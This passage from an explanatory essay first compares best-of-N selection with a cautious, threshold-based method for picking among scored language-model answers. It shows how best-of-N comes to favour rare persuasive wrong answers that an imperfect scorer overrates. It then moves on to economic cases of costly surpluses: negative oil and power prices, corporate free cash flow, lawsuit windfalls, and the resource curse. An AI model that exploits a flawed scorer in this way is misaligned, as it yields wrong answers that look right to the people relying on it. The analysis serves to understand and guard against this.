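| 2 billion | +4.1% | +5.6% | +15.4% | +18.4% |
| 3 billion | +12.1% | +12.0% | +41.7% | +41.5% |
| 7 billion | +13.1% | +12.4% | +21.7% | +26.7% |

This is a clean test of whether the chooser can ignore unwanted options, because the first answer always remains available, nobody else reacts, and the only goal is to be right. Best-of-N failed the test on school maths with the weakest scorer, but passed easily on both kinds of question with the other three.

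The cautious method works by refusing to let a high score outweigh everything else. It gives each answer a probability of

(how often the model produces it) × (its score − λ)/β,

or zero if its score is below λ. Someone chooses β in advance, with a larger β meaning more caution, and the method then sets λ so that the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose a model gives a right answer 49.9% of the time, an ordinary wrong answer 50% of the time, and a persuasive wrong answer 0.1% of the time. The scorer rates these at 0.8, 0.2 and 1. With ten answers, best-of-N is right 98.9% of the time, since the persuasive wrong answer rarely appears. With 8,192 answers it almost always appears, and best-of-N is right only 0.03% of the time. If β is 0.3, λ is about 0.2, and the cautious method is right 99.7% of the time. It is still more likely to pick a given persuasive answer than a given right one, but persuasive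 answers are so rare that it seldom picks one.

The best value of β depends on how inaccurate the scorer is and how often the model produces good answers, and the person choosing β may know neither. But Huang and colleagues prove that for any fixed β, the expected quality of the chosen answer never falls below a certain level, however many answers the model generates.

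## Records of markets, firms and states with more than they could use

Most of those experiments gave people or AI agents small surpluses for short periods. Markets, firms and governments have had much larger ones, and left records of what followed. But countries don't get oilfields at random, so a country with a surplus may differ from its neighbours in other ways that explain its problems. Prices are less open to this doubt. If people pay to get rid of something, we can infer without a comparison group that they expect to be worse off keeping it.

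### Paying someone to take the oil

US crude oil futures for May delivery closed at −$37.63 a barrel on 20 April 2020. According to the *Interim Staff Report* (2020) from the CFTC, the US futures regulator, this was the first time the contract had traded below zero since it began 37 years earlier. Each contract was for 1,000 barrels, to be delivered at Cushing, Oklahoma, where many pipelines meet. Most traders never want the oil, so they sell their contracts before trading ends, which for the May contract was on 21 April. Anyone who still holds a contract after that must take delivery.

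That spring the pandemic cut demand for oil much faster than producers cut supply. The tanks at Cushing were about half full in mid-March and 76% full by 17 April, and press reports suggested that customers had already booked most or all of the remaining space. A trader with no tank couldn't take delivery and couldn't lawfully dump the contract's 1,000 barrels. The trader could only pay someone else to take over the contract, which cost $37,630 at the closing price.

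Like the bill for clearing the factory, this is a cost of having the resource, not of getting it. It was worth paying only if finding a tank at a day's notice would have cost more.

The oil was still valuable, but it was a burden to traders who had nowhere to store it. The contract for June delivery closed the same day at $20.43. Anyone with an empty tank could be paid $37.63 to take a barrel in May and agree to sell it in June for $20.43, a gain of $58.06 before the cost of storage.

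Some holders were clearly desperate that afternoon, but it is less clear why they had to pay so much. The price fell from zero to −$39.55 between 2:08 and 2:28 p.m., and the tanks can't have filled up in twenty minutes. The next day the contract closed at $10.01. The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) concluded that the negative prices were mainly confined to the financial market, since the main international benchmark and most other American crude oils kept positive prices. CFTC staff pointed to the shortage of storage and an unusually large number of open contracts, but didn't identify a root cause. *Statement of Commissioner Dan M. Berkovitz Regarding the CFTC Staff Report* (Berkovitz, 2020) calls their work "incomplete and inadequate" for this reason. So the episode is good evidence that oil can be costly to hold and to discard, but −$37.63 is a poor estimate of what storing a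 barrel normally costs.

### Electricity that nobody wants

Negative prices are much more common for electricity, which is expensive to store and must be used as fast as power stations produce it. Bundesnetzagentur (2026), the German network regulator, counted negative wholesale prices in 573 of the 8,760 hours of 2025, up from 457 hours in 2024. According to its data service, SMARD, 345 of those hours in 2025 fell between April and June, when there is plenty of sun. The lowest price of that quarter was −€250.32 per megawatt hour, early in the afternoon of Sunday 11 May, when demand was low. Between July and September, according to SMARD, Germany had 136 hours with negative prices, and France, the Netherlands and Belgium had about 130 each.

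A power station could avoid these prices by switching off, but that may be expensive too. Suppose a coal plant has to produce at least 200 megawatts to keep running. Its fuel costs €30 per megawatt hour, the price is −€20, and a restart costs €40,000. Staying on for three hours at that price would lose €30,000, which is less than the cost of a restart, so the plant should keep running and pay others to take its power. Staying on for five hours would lose €50,000, so it should switch off.

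Open Energy Tracker, a site that publishes German energy data, gives two further reasons why renewable plants keep producing. Some have no equipment to switch them off, so their owners lack free disposal. Others receive a subsidy for what they produce. A solar farm that gets €60 per megawatt hour from the government will keep producing at any price above −€60, even if it could switch off for free. The surplus doesn't harm the farm in this case, and whoever pays for the subsidy bears the loss.

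Better ways to turn down production can therefore remove part of the problem. According to the *Market Report 2026* (2026) by Amprion, one of Germany's grid operators, new arrangements in 2025 for turning solar panels down when prices are negative eased the situation, although the number of hours with negative prices still rose.

### Why money and data rarely have negative prices

Between 2014 and 2022, the European Central Bank charged commercial banks for keeping money with it overnight, at a rate that reached 0.5% a year. A bank with a spare €1 million paid up to €5,000 a year to keep it there. This was a holding cost, but no bank had to pay anyone to take the money away, because it could always spend it, lend it or give it to its shareholders. Banknotes also limit how high such a charge can go, since banks can withdraw cash and store it in a vault once that becomes cheaper.

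Companies can store data cheaply and delete it for even less. Cloud storage has for years cost roughly two cents per gigabyte a month, so keeping a terabyte of old customer records costs about $240 a year. The risk of a data breach can cost more. IBM's 2025 survey of breached organisations put the average cost of a breach at $4.44 million. If keeping the records adds one chance in a thousand of such a breach each year, the expected loss is $4,440 a year, more than eighteen times the cost of storage.

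The company can avoid this loss by deleting the records, so nobody needs to pay others to take data. But deletion works only if the company can find every copy and no thief already has one.

### Firms with spare cash

A firm can easily dispose of money by paying it to shareholders. Jensen (1986), in *Agency Costs of Free Cash Flow, Corporate Finance, and Takeovers*, argued that managers often prefer not to. He defined *free cash flow* as the cash left after a firm has funded every project worth more than it costs. Shareholders want this money, but paying it out reduces what managers control. Managers also tend to earn more as sales grow, and a growing firm has more senior posts to offer its staff. So managers may spend the money on projects worth less than they cost.

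Jensen's main example was the oil industry. Oil prices rose tenfold between 1973 and the late 1970s. This left the companies with a great deal of cash just as falling consumption meant they should shrink. They kept drilling, though each dollar they spent on exploration and development produced less than a dollar's worth of oil, with estimates ranging from under 60 cents to 90 cents. They also bought businesses they knew little about. Mobil bought a retailer, and Exxon bought a maker of office equipment.

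Jensen proposed debt as a remedy. Suppose a firm has $100 million to spare each year. If it borrows $800 million at 10% and gives the money to its shareholders, it has to pay $80 million a year in interest, and its managers have only $20 million left to waste. Debt binds the managers more tightly than a promise of higher dividends, which they could later break, because lenders can take the firm to bankruptcy court if it stops paying. Like Schelling's buyer, the firm benefits from giving up options, though the danger comes from its own managers.

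The oil companies are weak evidence, because the price rise that gave them cash also changed what was worth drilling. Blanchard, Lopez-de-Silanes and Shleifer looked for firms that had received money for reasons unrelated to their prospects in *What do firms do with cash windfalls?* (1994). They began with 110 companies that had won or lost lawsuits between 1980 and 1986, and kept 11 winners. They excluded, for example, cases in which the firm still made the product in dispute or the verdict restrained a competitor. The remaining cases were old grievances, such as a telephone equipment maker's complaint against AT&T about products it no longer sold. After fees and taxes, the median award was worth 22% of the firm's assets.

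These firms had few good uses for the money. The median firm was worth only 52 cents on the market for each dollar of assets on its books, which suggests that investors expected poor returns from further investment. Managers serving their shareholders would have paid out most of the award or used it to reduce debt. The table shows how the managers used the money.

| In the years after the award | Median, as a share of the award |
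|---|---|
| Extra investment in the existing business | 6% |
| Purchases of other businesses | 101% |
| Extra dividends | 0% |
| Repurchases of shares | 29% |
| Extra cash pay for the top three executives | 16% |
| Increase in long-term debt | 15% |

(Each figure is a separate median, so they don't add up to 100%, and borrowing paid for some of the spending.)

In most of the share repurchases, the firms bought out large outside shareholders who might have challenged the managers. The firms also borrowed more, but they didn't pass the proceeds on to shareholders, as a firm following Jensen's remedy would. DASA, the telephone equipment maker, bought oil wells and a debt collection business, and within two years had disposed of two of its three new businesses. UNC, a mining company, moved into pilot training.

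Several firms used the money to close businesses they previously could not afford to close, which fits the shareholders' interests better. UNC spent about 54% of its award, or more than $90 million, on cleaning up uranium and other mining sites it already had.

Blanchard and colleagues estimated what the firms would have been worth after three years if they had put their research, investment and acquisition money in an account earning 10%. The median firm fell short of that estimate by $31 million on the simplest of three measures, about $20 million on another and only $55,000 on the third, so the estimated waste depends heavily on the assumptions.

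These comparisons also don't show whether shareholders would have been better off if the firm had lost its lawsuit. A firm that wins $10 million and wastes $7 million has served its shareholders badly, but they are still $3 million ahead. The median firm's market value rose by 15% of the award in the three days around the announcement, and by about a third of the award over ten days. Investors had probably expected part of the money. They seem to have thought that much of the rest would be wasted, but that the award still made the firm more valuable.

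Pennzoil may be an exception. It won about $2.3 billion from Texaco after fees and taxes, and Blanchard and colleagues estimate that it lost between $2 billion and $4 billion on poor investments. The upper part of that range exceeds the award. But the estimate covers everything Pennzoil invested in over three years, including some investments it would have made without the award.

Holding the cash seemed to carry a risk too, at least for the managers. Three of the 11 firms made no significant acquisitions, and all three merged with other companies within three years. Blanchard and colleagues suggest that cash attracts bidders, so managers who want to stay independent have to spend it before someone buys the firm for it. But three firms are very few, and one of them, Jamesbury, had built a new plant and paid out more than half its award in extra dividends instead of holding the cash.

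### Cash in a crisis

Jamesbury is also the only firm whose market value rose by more than its award when the news came out, perhaps because it could now build a plant it had been unable to finance. *The Marginal Value of Cash* (2025) notes that an extra dollar can be worth more or less than a dollar to a firm. Only a negative value would contradict the claim that more resources never hurt.

Cash is most valuable to firms when it is hard to borrow. Ran Duchin, Oguzhan Ozbas and Berk Sensoy (2010) studied American firms after credit became scarce in 2007, and found that those with low cash reserves cut investment the most. To reduce the chance that firms with more cash just had better managers or had foreseen the crisis, they measured reserves as much as four years in advance and checked that nothing similar had happened in the summers from 2003 to 2006. Wenzhi Ding, Ross Levine, Chen Lin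 and a colleague (2021) found that during the pandemic, share prices fell less for firms that had entered 2020 with more cash and less debt.

So money that looks like a surplus one year may be a reserve the next. The St. Louis Fed's *Financing R&D Spending* gives an example over a longer period. American firms accumulated cash from 1990 to 2010, and a shareholder in 2005 might reasonably have called it free cash flow. In recent years, their cash ratios have fallen while their research spending has risen with investment in AI, which suggests that they saved at least part of the cash to pay for later innovation.

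### Rival groups and a windfall

Managers and shareholders disagree about how to use a firm's money, but a firm has only one set of managers. In some countries, several groups can each take public money without the others' consent. *The Voracity Effect* (Lane and Tornell, 1999) models how a windfall affects such countries. Each group, such as a provincial government, a strong union or a protected industry, can demand payments from the government, which funds them by taxing the formal economy. The group can then move the money into a shadow sector, such as a secret foreign bank account, where it earns less but can't be taxed.

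An earlier version, *Voracity and Growth* (1997), gives a simple example. Let α be the return on capital in the formal sector and β the lower return in the shadow sector. If two groups take shares x₁ and x₂ of the formal capital each year, that capital grows at the rate

α − x₁ − x₂.

Each group takes as much as it can without making the other prefer the shadow sector. Group 2 therefore raises x₂ until α − x₂ = β, and group 1 does the same. Both take α − β, so the formal sector grows at

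α − 2(α − β) = 2β − α.

A higher α slows growth. If higher export prices raise the formal return by two points, each group takes two points more, so together they take four more.

The table shows the effect of raising α from 10% to 12% when β is 7%. With n groups, each takes (α − β)/(n − 1).

| Number of groups | Each takes, before | Each takes, after | Growth before | Growth after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
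| 2 | 3% | 5% | 4% | 2% |
| 4 | 1% | 1.7% | 6% | 5.3% |
| 11 | 0.3% | 0.5% | 6.7% | 6.5% |

More groups do less damage, because each has to allow for the others' demands. A single group would do no damage, since it would keep everything in the formal sector except what it consumed, and a higher return would make it richer. The same is true of several groups that cooperate, or that are kept by law from taking public money at will.

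Slower growth doesn't necessarily mean that the groups themselves are worse off. Suppose group 1 also has capital b₁ in the shadow sector and consumes c₁ a year. It can draw on the whole of the formal capital K, so the total within its reach is K + b₁, which grows each year by

(α − x₂)K + βb₁ − c₁ = β(K + b₁) − c₁.

The windfall raised α, but α no longer appears, because group 2 has taken the whole increase. Both groups can consume exactly as much as before, so neither gains from the windfall, and neither would have grounds to veto it in a vote. People outside the groups who work in the formal sector would have more reason to object.

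Others have questioned how often this would happen. Strulik (2012), in *The voracity effect revisited*, shows that if people are fairly unwilling to shift consumption between years, the same model has another equilibrium in which nobody invests in the shadow sector and every group does at least as well. Claeys and Maravalle, in *Policy Rent Seeking, Growth and Inequality in a Model with Voracity*, find that the effect is weaker when some groups have more bargaining power than others, and that adding a group can then speed growth up or slow it down. They also argue that Lane and Tornell mixed two units of measurement. With that corrected, a rise in export prices no longer triggers the struggle, though a rise in productivity still does. Economists have often used the model to explain what happens to countries that strike oil, and this correction would make it a poor explanation.

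### Is there a resource curse?

Many economists have argued that countries rich in oil or minerals grow more slowly than others, a pattern known as the *resource curse*. Rival groups are only one possible reason. In *Natural Resources*, van der Ploeg (2011) also surveys the idea that oil exports push up the value of a country's currency, which makes its factories' goods too expensive to sell abroad. He concludes that resources can be either a curse or a blessing.

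*The Paradox of Plenty*, a meta-analysis of 1,419 estimates from 69 studies, found a mild resource curse in developing countries and none elsewhere. The indirect effects suggested that the curse disappears where institutions are best. This fits the contrast in *Why do some resource-abundant countries succeed while others do not?* (Torvik, 2009) between Nigeria and Venezuela, which did badly, and Norway and Botswana, which did well.

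Part of the resource curse may come from how researchers measure resources. Suppose two countries each produce $10 billion of copper a year, but one has a $100 billion economy and the other has a $50 billion economy after a civil war. Copper makes up 10% of the first economy and 20% of the second, so the poorer country looks more dependent on copper, although the war made it poor. Viguié (2026), in *The Natural Resources Curse and Critical Raw Materials*, argues that this makes such shares misleading and compares them with production per person. He finds no robust effect of critical minerals on growth across countries.

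Comparing places within countries avoids some of these difficulties. Hodler, Lechner and Raschky, in *Reassessing the Resource Curse Using Causal Machine Learning*, used data from 3,800 districts in sub-Saharan Africa. On average, mining increased both economic development and conflict. Its effects were better where institutions were good and ethnic diversity was low. Development and conflict also increased when the world price of a local mineral rose, but institutions made little difference to these effects. This second result is harder to dismiss than the first, because world prices don't depend much on what happens in one district. It counts against the view that good institutions are enough to prevent the harm.

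The resource may also change institutions. *Institutional dynamics produce resource curse traps* (2026) models communities in which the extractive industry and local institutions affect each other, which makes it difficult to say which of them caused a bad outcome. Averages also hide who bears the bad outcome. In their literature overview, *Dutch Disease and the Resource Curse*, Menon and Rodgers (2026) stress that the social effects of extraction differ between women and men.

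### One owner or several

We can separate the harm a resource does from the harm of disagreement by asking whether the loss would remain if one owner with one goal held everything. The loss on the barrel at Cushing would remain, because a sole owner without a tank would still have to pay someone to take the oil. A sole owner of a coal plant would also still have to pay to restart it.

A firm with spare cash would avoid most of the loss if one owner ran it alone, because that owner could leave the money in the bank and refuse every bidder. In leveraged buyouts, a few investors buy a firm mostly with borrowed money, and the managers often get 15–20% of the shares. Jensen reports that buyers who took firms private paid, on average, over 50% more than the market price. Part of that premium may reflect tax savings, but its size suggests that bringing the interests of owners and managers closer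 together is worth a great deal.

The lawsuit winners give only weak support to the idea that managers who own more of a firm pay out more of a windfall. Howell and Jamesbury paid out 43% and 56% of their awards in extra dividends, and their managers owned about a third and a quarter of the shares, respectively. No other firm paid out more than 5%. But managers held over half the voting shares at Bio-Rad, which paid nothing extra, and more than a third of the shares at San/Bar, which paid 1%. Owning a large part of a firm evidently doesn't stop managers from preferring to keep its cash.

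Mines are a mixed case. Sometimes rival groups inside a government fight over the revenue, which is the same problem Hugh has with the field. But a mine's value can also lead armed outsiders to attack it, which harms even a united community.

Disagreement does not always lead a state to waste a windfall. Norwegian parties argue about public spending, but the state puts its oil revenue into a fund that invests abroad. Under a rule that most of the parties accept, the government aims to spend only about 3% of the fund in an average year. The parties can argue over how to spend that 3%, but none of them can take the rest for itself.
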